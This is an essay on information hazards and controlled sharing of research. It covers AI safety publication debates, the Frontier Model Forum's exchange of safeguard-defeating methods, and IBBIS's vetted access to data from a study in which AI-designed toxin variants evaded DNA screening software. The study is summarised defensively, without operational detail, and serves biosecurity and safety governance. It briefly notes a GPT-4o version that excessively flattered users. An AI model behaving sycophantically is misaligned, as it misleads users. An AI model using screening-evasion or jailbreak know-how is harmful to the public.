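Some authors now invite AI systems to read their private drafts. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* describes an editor LessWrong introduced in March 2026, which lets authors share a draft through a link and choose whether people with the link can comment or edit. An author can give the same link to an AI assistant, which can then read the draft and comment in the margin. This may help someone who has no colleagues to ask. But if the assistant runs on an AI company's computers, its user is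 sending the draft to that company, which the researcher with the training method would particularly want to avoid.

### Platforms built since 2022

As of mid-2026, there was no sign of a platform like porby's for AI safety researchers, although IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, runs a repository open only to vetted readers. Albert (2025), in *Ethics Nexus*, proposed an international charity through which organisations could share safety knowledge while protecting their own secrets.

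The closest thing in AI to such a platform is a channel between large companies. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by the AI industry. Its director, Meserole (2026), testified that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information. The legal questions that porby had left open took considerable work. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), the Forum's staff had spent the previous year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers.

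The agreement covers weaknesses in AI models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples such as methods for getting past a model's safeguards, help with biological or chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. A new alignment technique does not clearly fit any of these categories, and *On closed-door AI safety research* pointed out that the published terms did not seem to include ways of making models safer.

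By February 2026, the members had gone somewhat further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reported that they had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of methods for defeating safeguards, and improved safety protocols, with arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. One online forum user had earlier warned that industry bodies range from powerful institutions to low-effort publicity, and had asked about the Forum's staff, budget and independence. The update describes real exchanges, which is encouraging, but it gives no figures and comes from the organisation itself. In May 2026, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) still called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage companies to share.

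This channel could help porby's frustrated employee, and real employees seem to be in a similar position. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. A researcher still at OpenAI said that the company did publish most of its work on extreme risks, so the unpublished work may be mainly more practical, such as preventing abuse. Employees would still need the company's agreement to share a finding, but managers who refuse to publish it might agree to show it to five other firms under contract.

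The Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies most able to use the researcher's training method to build more powerful AI, and she could not join in any case. The Forum plans to try sharing information with outsiders, starting with other companies that build the most advanced AI.

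## The dispute over whether alignment research should be public

MIRI kept its own research private and left other groups free to publish. In May 2024, Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, asked the whole field to be quiet. Leake, a co-founder of the alignment group Orthogonal and its head of research, wanted ideas about AI to pass only between trusted alignment researchers. Her argument has three premises:

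1. Hardly any research helps alignment alone. A design for an aligned AI is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, and anyone building AI can use work that makes it more helpful or easier to understand.
2. Aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is harder than building one. More people are trying to build one, and they have more money.
3. What matters is whether alignment succeeds first, so researchers should ask whether a result helps alignment *more* than it helps capabilities.

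She concluded that publishing usually helps capabilities more than alignment, and that researchers should keep their ideas private even though this would slow alignment down. She also suggested that people who focus on alignment may reason better than average. If so, they are more likely to already have the ideas they need, and publishing would mostly inform people working on capabilities.

The larger size of the capabilities field does not by itself show that publishing an idea would speed up capabilities more than alignment. If an idea makes everyone who reads it 1% faster, both fields speed up by 1% and neither gains on the other. Leake needs a further assumption, such as that a bigger field is more likely to contain someone who can use the idea. That is plausible for a cheaper way of training models, but less so for a theory of how an AI might deceive its makers.

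### Leake's answers to objections

Some researchers defend a post by saying that its contents are already public. Leake replied that being public is a matter of degree, because most people have not noticed most of what is public, and a new post draws attention to it. Conjecture had hidden its interest in published techniques for the same reason. Leake also told people who expected their own work to have little impact that many small impacts add up, and that a small push in the wrong direction still makes things worse.

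Her first answer is convincing. The second assumes researchers can tell which direction they are pushing in, which is the point in dispute. One reader objected that someone who tolerates no capabilities progress could never discuss AI in a group.

Leake admitted that there was no infrastructure for sharing such research privately, so she advised people to keep their ideas to themselves. She advised those who found this difficult to stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game. Under her proposal, anyone without trusted colleagues would share their ideas with no one. She accepted that this would make alignment harder to solve, but thought it better than letting people casually post interpretability research.

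She was milder in the discussion, saying she mainly wanted people to consider whether to publish, because many did so by default. When someone asked what was good to publish, she favoured research on what goals to give an AI over research on how to instil them. Her examples included decision theory and corrigibility, the study of AI systems that let people correct them. Another reader doubted that some of these topics were safe to publish.

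### Replies from Gao, Chan and others

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, sympathised with caution but thought Leake's advice would substantially harm alignment. He argued that ideas which help capabilities a lot are hard to find, and that most AI papers contain none. He also argued that even a good idea persuades few people unless its author has strong experimental results or a reputation for being right, because other researchers are busy with their own ideas, already have more than they can test, and don't know which ones work.

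Gao also thought that people were already too scared to speak, and that some were becoming too scared to think about capabilities at all. He thought it was valuable for alignment researchers to understand how the best capabilities researchers expected to reach AGI.

Lawrence Chan agreed, noting that the history of machine learning is full of brilliant ideas that turned out to be useless. People outside the leading companies can't see how far ahead those companies are, so they easily overrate their own discoveries, and they go on doing so if they are too frightened to test them. Chan thought alignment researchers needed outside criticism more than capabilities researchers did. Someone with a new training technique can run it and see whether the model's errors fall, but there is no such test for most theories about deceptive AI.

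These replies are strongest for untested ideas, and they may be weaker now than in 2024. If AI systems can run experiments easily, developers can try many ideas they would once have ignored. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated research may speed up capabilities more than safety, because progress in safety is harder to measure. Chan's point about testing leads to the same worry.

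Another reader thought the field's best people could not do their best thinking in "paranoid secrecy", and saw no principled way to decide who counted as a trusted alignment researcher. The reader asked whether it was also wrong to invent music generators, which attract money to AI, or to model how monkeys see, which may improve machine vision, and whether Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should have kept quiet too.

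Oliver Habryka made the best case he could for Leake's side. He argued that an AI that helps its user today may still be dangerous when it becomes more powerful, and that helpful products attract investment that speeds up the development of more powerful AI. His reply suggests judging research results by whether they make AI more profitable without making powerful AI safer. This test is less useful for deciding which people to trust.

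### An argument from numbers

Ryan Greenblatt argued that Leake's second premise counts against her position. He estimated that at least ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups were equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities by less than 10%. He therefore thought that ending publication would be a very bad trade if it slowed safety research by half.

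His argument can be made more general. Suppose there are $R$ capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Let $f$ be the capabilities progress that results from one safety researcher's publications, as a fraction of what a capabilities researcher produces, and let $d$ be the share of safety progress lost if everyone stops publishing. If private work has no spillover, publishing improves the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress when

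$$\frac{1}{R+f} > \frac{1-d}{R}, \quad\text{or}\quad f < \frac{Rd}{1-d}$$

With $R = 10$ and Greenblatt's figure of a 50% loss of safety progress from secrecy, publishing is better unless a safety researcher contributes more than ten times as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. If secrecy reduces safety progress by only 10%, the limit falls to 1.1 times. At 2% it is 0.2 times, and Leake's position starts to look reasonable. The result depends heavily on how much secrecy slows safety research, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

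Greenblatt's ratio is at least plausible. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers made up 6.4% of the accepted papers it examined from 2025, up from 0.5% in 2020. Excluding papers on AI ethics, the 2025 set had about 14 other papers for each safety paper. But many of those other papers have little to do with powerful AI, and the count leaves out unpublished work at companies.

A weakness of the formula is that it uses an average, which can hide the large effect of a single result. One commenter replied to Greenblatt that one safety technique had turned OpenAI's "weird text predictors" into a very useful product. If a few results cause most of the harm, researchers could withhold only those and publish the rest, provided they could recognise the harmful ones.

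### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts that researchers could investigate. They could trace how often successful AI systems use ideas from safety work, and ask the engineers who built those systems whether they would have found the ideas anyway. They could also compare the progress of safety teams that publish with that of similar teams that don't. Chan asked Leake for a few examples of harmful publications, or for a trusted third party to check her examples if they were too dangerous to name.

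Two people discussing *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 forum post, nearly bet on whether good engineers would put any of the interpretability work of Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, among the ten most useful things to read. The sceptic put the odds at about 4 to 1 against, and the other would have bet on Olah at 2 to 1, so both should have been happy with those terms. A survey would have been cheap, but it would have measured only what engineers find useful to read, which is quite different from what speeds up AI.

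Researchers can also measure whether their own methods improve safety relative to general capabilities, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed. *Safetywashing* (2024) recommended that people who design safety tests report how closely the scores correlate with capabilities. These measurements would identify a method that makes a model safer only by making it more capable, but they would not predict whether someone else will later use an insight from the research for another purpose.

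Evidence cannot settle who deserves trust, or how much delay in useful AI is worth a given reduction in risk.

### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the technique that had made OpenAI's models so useful. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Several safety researchers developed RLHF as a first step towards supervising more powerful systems.

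Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that this work did a great deal to speed up AI. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, and WebGPT, which could search the internet. Alignment researchers worked on WebGPT partly because they thought looking things up might make a model more honest. One team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web. At DeepMind, a safety researcher led development of a similar chatbot, Sparrow, which Ngo considers important for Google's later Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said that the raw models were not very compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

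Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks it mattered much less. In his view, ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. He has also argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

Ngo answered the first point by citing an experiment by OpenAI. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger that OpenAI had trained on example answers. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, cautioned that InstructGPT had probably learned to please those particular raters. Even so, the gap was so large that RLHF very likely made chatbots better sooner. How much sooner is harder to say, since a company that wanted a popular chatbot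 had good reason to look for a similar method.

This is the best-documented case of spillover from safety research, but it is weaker evidence for Leake's remedy. According to Ngo, OpenAI reused code from WebGPT in ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, brought the case for larger language models to DeepMind when he moved there from OpenAI. A ban on publishing would not have prevented either transfer. Greenblatt had similarly said that safety-minded people had probably sped up AI substantially, but by working directly on capabilities.

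Some people welcome the overlap between alignment and capabilities research. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that alignment techniques can make models more capable, which gives companies a commercial reason to use them. Leake complains that companies may take the extra capability and still fail to solve the harder problem.

### Ideas that researchers kept to themselves

Ngo also reports that, more than a year before it became mainstream, a pseudonymous researcher called Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering. Janus didn't publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. In a reply to *What just happened?*, a member of the research group ACS said the group had discussed giving models room to think and better software for acting on their own at a retreat in early 2023. The group saw these as easy ways to improve capabilities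 and wrote nothing about them.

These stories count against Gao's claim that useful ideas are hard to find, although people are more likely to remember ideas that later succeeded than ones that would have failed. The stories also count against the value of staying silent, because other people found chain-of-thought prompting anyway. Janus probably delayed it by well under a year, if at all, since others were looking for ways to improve the same models.

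The member said that holding back its ideas had hurt ACS, which got almost no credit for them and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A group that had published the same ideas might have grown.

### The 2023 debate about interpretability

The interpretability debate began with H3, a language-model design from December 2022 that had worried some safety researchers. H3 drew on work at Anthropic about how models pick up patterns from the text in front of them. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation for attention in a standard model, while the corresponding computation in H3 slightly more than doubles. The paper on Hyena, a later design that built on H3, cited the same research.

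A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of no such idea that had improved a leading model, but considered this weak reassurance because few ideas of any kind last and a single success could matter a great deal. By contrast, Christopher Potts counted H3 among many cases in which interpretability had improved models in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, though he could not name a comparable success for safety. When a version of GPT-4o flattered its users excessively, OpenAI found the problem by watching the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, as far as is publicly known without using interpretability.

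This record partly supports Leake, since the field had contributed more to capabilities than to safety. But the gains in both were modest, and the dispute was mainly about what would happen if interpretability became much better.

One participant in the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* expected the benefits of interpretability for alignment and for capabilities to grow together. Someone who understood a game-playing network well enough to rewrite it by hand could probably control and improve it. On this view, interpretability research is safe to publish only while it is too weak to help much with alignment.

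Another participant quoted a defence of openness, which argued that popular programs improve because thousands of users report faults, add options and rewrite parts of the code, while secret tools get no such help. Its writer would accept AI arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. This is a good argument for releasing software, but a weaker one for publishing a single theoretical insight, which a small group can understand and use without thousands of testers.

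The original post recommended "differential publishing", in which researchers first show results with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish low-risk results widely. It ranked the options by audience, from a private Google Doc, through LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, to an online preprint and finally a conference. It also warned researchers not to be reassured because their past papers had done no harm. If one paper in a hundred did serious harm, a researcher would still have a 95% chance of publishing five that did none.

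The researchers whose views appeared in the post disagreed. Stephen Casper thought that work too risky to publish often should not be done at all. Neel Nanda thought choosing good projects mattered more than rules about publishing them, and told beginners not to worry because a first project was very unlikely to produce a real advance. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared its findings freely among its members but with no one else. He later wrote that the field was probably not yet close to dangerous insights and that its growth was important, but that it would need to become private before it succeeded.

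By 2026, some companies were trying to use interpretability to build models as well as to study them. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a plan to use interpretability to understand and guide what a model learns in training. Nanda defended such research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, but said he saw no imminent risk or benefit because it would be so awkward to fit into the training of leading models. If he is right, researchers still have some time to agree on what to restrict.

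Speeding up AI would do less harm if safety research depended on better models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) used an AI model to score 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. Only 2.7% needed the most advanced models for their main result, although stronger models had helped with another 33%. Among the most-cited quarter of the papers, 7.3% needed the most advanced models. In interpretability, 86.5% of the work had been done with weaker models or none. Faster progress in AI therefore helps safety researchers somewhat, but they could do most of this work without it.

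### Who should write the rules

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had asked for an AI infohazard policy in September 2020. She wanted alignment researchers to debate in public what they should withhold. ArnoldIT's *Infohazards* (2020), a post on a technology blog, presented her request as a call for experts in computing and government to discuss how to control AI. Kosoy had wanted guidance only for her own research and that of people with similar worries.

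One commenter told Kosoy that rules from outside a field make its members defensive. She explained that the rules were for alignment researchers. The commenter still thought it unwise for them to decide what to withhold without involving the wider machine learning field, whose work the rules would affect. Kosoy replied that she wanted to withhold information from that field. She thought most of its work was actively harmful and did not expect its members to accept her assumptions.

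Kosoy is right that researchers don't need the whole field's permission to keep their own ideas private. The objection is stronger if the rules also bind people who don't share her assumptions, such as academics on a joint project, or are written in the hope that AI companies will follow them. Those people and companies will want a say in what counts as dangerous.

Someone else proposed starting more simply, with a page of advice that included a list of trusted people willing to discuss a worrying result in confidence. This would not require agreement about the whole field. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) later suggested that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of whether its method would help malicious or irresponsible people misuse AI. The wider field could adopt this more easily.

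### What each side would restrict

Under Leake's approach, researchers would publish work that persuades people not to build dangerous AI, and perhaps some theory about what goals to give AI. They would share nearly everything else only with alignment researchers they trust, or with nobody if they knew none. Under Casper's advice, researchers would have less to share because they would avoid many of the risky projects.

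Gao's argument supports publishing most ideas, particularly untested ones. Chan made an exception for simple tricks that improve training and have worked in small or medium-sized experiments, and asked people to reconsider publishing them. He suggested that researchers form lasting, high-trust groups, share results within them, and consider the side effects before releasing results more widely, perhaps in stages. Soares would extend these groups across organisations and use them to share fundamental discoveries about how models work.

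Another alignment researcher, who preferred to decide case by case, kept some ideas private until other people published them. If an idea is necessary for building AGI, somebody will eventually find it, and alignment researchers can then discuss it freely. The restriction therefore has a natural end, unlike those in MIRI's and Conjecture's policies.

The training method that saves a third of the computing power falls under Chan's exception once its author has tested it, so he and Leake would both hesitate to post it. They would disagree about her untested notes on how a model might hide its intentions. Leake would have her show the notes only to people she trusted, while Chan would want them posted so that other researchers could look for mistakes.

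## Vetted access to biosecurity data at IBBIS

Biosecurity researchers have built something close to the platform that porby wanted for AI safety. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds sensitive data and code that outsiders can apply to see. It set up the system for the Paraphrase Project, in which a Microsoft-led team tested whether AI could help someone buy the DNA for a dangerous protein.

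A scientist who has designed a protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Some poisons are proteins, so responsible companies check who their customers are and run software that compares each order with known toxins and viruses. AI design tools weaken the software check because they can propose a protein that has a similar shape to a known toxin, and perhaps the same effect, but whose DNA is too different for the software to match.

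### Testing the screening software

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft protein engineer, used freely available AI tools to design thousands of variants of the poison ricin. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run the designs through their screening software. Horvitz said on a Microsoft Research podcast that neither company's software detected the variants. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tested 10,000 variants and caught almost none.

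Ricin might have been an unusual case, so a larger team repeated the test with 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. The test included more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team used a computer to predict each variant's shape, without making any of them in a laboratory, then scored how reliable the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original protein's. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, so they were the most important for the software to catch.

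The team tested four screening tools. The original versions differed considerably, and some flagged hardly any of the most likely variants. After the updates, the tools flagged about 97% of these variants on average, according to the paper in *Science*.

Nobody knows how many of the designs would be poisonous. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that getting from a design to a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs may be impractical to make. Wittmann and others later tested harmless proteins in the laboratory, with fairly reassuring results. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) took these results as evidence that existing AI tools may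 not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the updated software.

### Telling the companies first

Horvitz's team used coordinated disclosure, telling the people who could fix the flaw long before telling the public. A White House biosecurity official called the flaw the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using a computer security term for a weakness that defenders don't yet know about. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council had told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute the draft paper.

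The team still had to decide whom to tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. This resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether people would have had the knowledge anyway. The rule is easy to apply, but it measures only ability, and a skilled person with bad intentions might never have thought of the experiment until someone mentioned it.

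Wittmann said the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two, and that he and his colleagues wrote their first paper within a month. In about July 2024, they told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. That December they posted a paper that left out many details, and *Science* published a fuller one in October 2025. Wittmann said the team spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish and how.

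Much of the delay came from contradictory advice. Some experts told the team never to share information about such a dangerous subject, and others said that nobody could build defences without it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the paper's authors, said that the reviewers' opinions depended on their personal tolerance for risk. He said the most cautious could have an outsized influence because authors removed information until everyone was satisfied.

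This is another case of the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If five reviewers each independently object to 20% of the harmless details, and one objection is enough to remove a detail, only 33% of the harmless details will survive. Diggans wanted agreed definitions of a significant hazard, so that reviewers who disagreed would at least mean the same thing by the term.

The question reviewers are asked may also affect how easily they agree. EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, asked its outside reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones, and they agreed with each other fairly easily. However, they were judging a different product, and reviewers who set aside remote dangers will have less to disagree about.

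*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, and the reviewers asked for some of the details that the team had withheld. Horvitz then proposed that a permanent gatekeeper hold the sensitive material, and took the idea to IBBIS.

### How the IBBIS system works

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and another of the paper's authors, explained how the team decided what to restrict. For each item, it asked whether publication would make an attack easier for someone who could already build the whole system from free tools. This allowed it to publish more than it had at first, and left three tiers of restricted material:

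1. The altered protein sequences, which would save an attacker some work.
2. The same sequences with a record of which ones the software had flagged, which would save more.
3. The code that produced them, which the team considered the most sensitive.

A researcher who wants any of this data applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews the request. Alexanian said that IBBIS borrowed from the way DNA companies check their customers, and that it expects to approve applicants unless it finds a reason to exclude them. An applicant without a recognisable institution can explain why. If the committee refuses a request, it sends the applicant its reasons, which the applicant can dispute.

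Successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the terms vary with the material and include a promise not to disclose it. IBBIS can lift the restrictions when the risk subsides, and if it can no longer run the system, another trusted organisation is to take over. This plan improves on MIRI's 2018 policy, which had no test for when an idea had become safe, and on Conjecture's rules, which did not provide for the company closing. Someone must still judge when the risk has subsided.

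Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely, following the example of a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. porby could find nobody keen to run a hub for alignment research, but an endowment can pay someone to do such work. However, a scientist who wants to find fault with the study has to apply to an organisation that receives Microsoft's money and employs one of the study's authors. Written reasons for refusals give some protection against abuse, but a committee whose members had no connection with the paper would give more.

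The system would be less useful to the researcher with the cheaper training method, because she would have to keep the idea itself private. The Paraphrase team could publish its general idea because the sensitive part was the finished work, which an attacker would otherwise have to redo.

### What an ordinary reader can check

The *Science* paper describes how the team chose the proteins, how it scored the variants and how many of them the software caught overall. That is enough for readers to question the reasoning, as Krasnogor did when he asked whether the designs were practical to make. But readers without access can't rerun the code, inspect the sequences or confirm which ones the software flagged. A skilled reader could check whether the general result holds by building a similar system from free tools, but would still need screening software to test.

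In their 2026 paper, Wittmann and colleagues identify the makers of the four screening tools only by number. This keeps an attacker from choosing the company with the weakest software and spares that company embarrassment. The company's customers and regulators also can't identify it from the paper.

The public part was still persuasive. Alexanian said that in January 2025, people who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design were excited to see a paper with concrete results, after reading several about AI and biosecurity that contained little data. They must have meant the December version, which left out much of what *Science* later printed. Readers may need far less detail to believe that a problem exists than to check or repeat the work.

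### Evidence of use

There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied to IBBIS, how long they waited or how many it refused. No independent team appears to have repeated the study with the restricted data so far. Alexanian had hoped that many people would apply and that those who failed would explain what went wrong. The application figures would therefore be well worth publishing, and they would not reveal anything about toxins.

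The original researchers have made the clearest use of the stored data. For the 2026 paper, Wittmann and colleagues took 5,505 of the sequences, including some of the unaltered originals, and tested whether the updated software could still recognise short pieces of them. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The result is useful, but most of the paper's authors had worked on the original study, so it provides little evidence of how the system treats outside researchers. The paper's supplementary data are also available only through IBBIS.

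Review times at Biohub, a research organisation, give a rough idea of how long a stranger might wait for similar access. People who want to use its biological AI models with restricted keywords or sequences fill in a short form, and Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says a review may take up to 30 days. A month's wait is a serious problem for a student with one summer to finish a thesis, though a minor one in a two-year project.

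At the National Academies workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued for open science by default, with controlled access only where there was a very specific need. He thought researchers should consider the risks well before publication, when they can still decide not to do the work. He also noted that many people who build biological AI tools don't care about journals and post their models online. *Science* can only require people to use IBBIS if they submit a paper to it.

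When the study was published, the Science Media Centre collected comments from three professors, who discussed the danger and the fixes but did not mention the restricted data.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The American government had tried to arrange vetted access to biological research more than a decade earlier, for two papers about bird flu. The H5N1 strain had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

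That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government said it would find a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as health officials watching for similar changes in wild viruses. The editors of *Science* took the recommendation seriously but wanted a written plan for supplying the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

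The plan was never carried out. Nobody had settled who would hold the details, who would qualify to see them or who would decide. American law made restricted sharing harder, because the public can request many government records and export rules that exempt published research may still cover research shared only with selected foreigners. In February 2012, the World Health Organization met in Geneva with a small group, mostly flu researchers, who concluded that a restricted-access system could not be ready soon and that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay.

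The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the main results of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The lack of a workable system was one reason for the change. The authors had also explained their results more clearly, and Fouchier's revised paper made his virus seem less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed.

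IBBIS had several advantages over that attempt. Horvitz's team had almost two years to design its system, an existing organisation to run it and money to pay for it, whereas the government had a few months and two journals waiting to publish. A nonprofit in Geneva is also not subject to American requests for government records, though export rules could still be a problem. DNA companies had already updated their software by the time the Paraphrase paper came out, but there was no comparable way to protect the world's population against a new flu virus, so the bird flu details were probably more dangerous to release. Many more people also had an urgent reason to want them.

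### Rules for biological tools and data

IBBIS controls access to the material from particular studies. Two proposals from early 2026 would extend vetted access to whole classes of AI tools and data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, published one of them, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), in January. It starts from the problem that a tool for predicting how easily a new virus spreads could help someone develop a vaccine or design a worse virus.

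*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, summarises the scheme. NTI sorts tools into four levels of risk. A program that predicts which proteins interact would be at the lowest level, while a model trained on the genomes of very dangerous viruses or bacteria and on laboratory data about what their genes do would be at the highest. The checks on users depend on the tool's risk level and on how much of the tool they receive. They range from none to documents about the specific project and supervision by the user's institution.

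NTI prefers developers to let people use the riskier tools over the internet without giving them a copy. The developer can then watch for misuse, keep the safeguards working and withdraw access. IBBIS can't do this with sequences it has already sent to an approved reader. Online access might suit some AI safety research, such as a model that researchers have trained to deceive, but it would not work for a written idea.

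*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* rates the framework highly but argues that it neglects the people who would have to follow it. University promotion committees have only recently begun to value software that anyone can download, and most would give little credit for a tool that users have to apply for. The academic who built it would also have to keep the service running for years. Jamie Yassif of NTI said at the National Academies workshop that academics and small companies could not afford such systems and that governments would need to help pay. Funding would cover the running costs, but universities would still have to change how they judge their staff.

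The other proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in February 2026. It would sort biological data into five levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, based on how much the data could help an AI model do something dangerous. The levels are similar to the safety levels laboratories use for handling germs. The proposal would leave nearly all data open and restrict mainly new data on viruses, especially results that connect a virus's genes with how it spreads or how ill it makes people. Governments would reconsider the limits regularly.

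There is some evidence that withholding data would work. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its ESM3 model, and the model did much worse on tasks involving viruses. Another biological model, Evo 2, showed a similar weakness after its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life. But these omissions were voluntary, and someone else can train a model further on viral data that is already public. Removing the data also made ESM3 less valuable to the many scientists who use such models to study viruses and develop vaccines, according to EvolutionaryScale's Nick Sofroniew.

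More than 100 researchers have endorsed the approach, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). The proposal compares it with the rules for medical records, which scientists can study if they accept limits that protect patients' privacy. The comparison shows that researchers will put up with applications and agreements. But a stolen medical record harms mainly the person it describes, while a single leaked copy of a dangerous dataset could be enough to train a model that anyone can use.

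Vetting also tends to favour people at famous institutions. Under the *Science* proposal, governments would keep security rules from shutting out researchers from poorer institutions and countries. At the National Academies workshop, Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested asking these researchers to help design the rules. IBBIS is willing to hear from people without a recognisable institution, which is a good start, but applicants who have to explain their circumstances are still at a disadvantage.

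Outbreaks are a harder problem because scientists need to share data quickly with people they have never met, and a 30-day review would take up most of the first month. Governments could approve key laboratories in advance or relax the rules in an emergency, but the data scientists most want during an outbreak may be the same data the higher levels are meant to protect.

### Unwritten secrecy among effective altruists

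IBBIS tells people how to apply and, if it refuses them, why. One writer on effective altruism's online forum complained that the movement's biosecurity community had nothing comparable. Experienced members disagreed about what was too dangerous to discuss, and newcomers could not easily find out where the limits were, since explaining why something is hazardous may spread the hazard. The writer said that Open Philanthropy in effect controlled all of the movement's efforts to bring people into biosecurity. Its staff, the writer said, were unusually cautious even for experts and had too little time to explain their thinking to people individually.

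The writer says newcomers responded by deferring to their seniors. A biosecurity researcher who read a draft of the complaint said that many junior people fixed on a few approved ideas, and that some had asked whether the researcher would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options. Other promising defences got little attention.

The writer's example was a plan to stockpile good respirators. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion. They last only about five years, so replacing them would cost around $8 billion a year, not including storage. To justify this, advocates would have to argue that a pandemic could do irreversible damage and that respirators would help, which means describing the pandemic in some detail. If they refuse, officials have to take the argument on trust. A professor sympathetic to the movement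 had said they couldn't understand how its members expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss its nature.

The writer suggested a manual on what not to share, a hotline that newcomers could text with questions, and a secure forum with controlled membership. Even an overly cautious manual would probably help most people, because newcomers who don't know the limits tend to stay well inside them. The manual would have to describe hazardous topics in general terms, so doubtful cases would go to the hotline. The forum would be the most useful for serious work and the hardest to run, for the same reasons that had stopped similar plans in AI safety.

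A biosecurity grant manager at Effective Giving, which advises donors, agreed that the problem was real but thought that information hazards explained only part of it. Effective Giving published little because writing things up took time and because it worried about its reputation and its relationships with future donors. These obstacles seemed easier to remove than the disagreement about hazards. The community could also talk more openly about subjects that were not very dangerous, such as how to maintain the international norm against biological weapons.

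## Outside evaluators with access to confidential lab material

IBBIS sends its restricted data to scientists it approves. AI companies instead keep their most sensitive material on their own premises and let a few outsiders examine it there. The outsiders write a public report, from which the company may remove confidential details.

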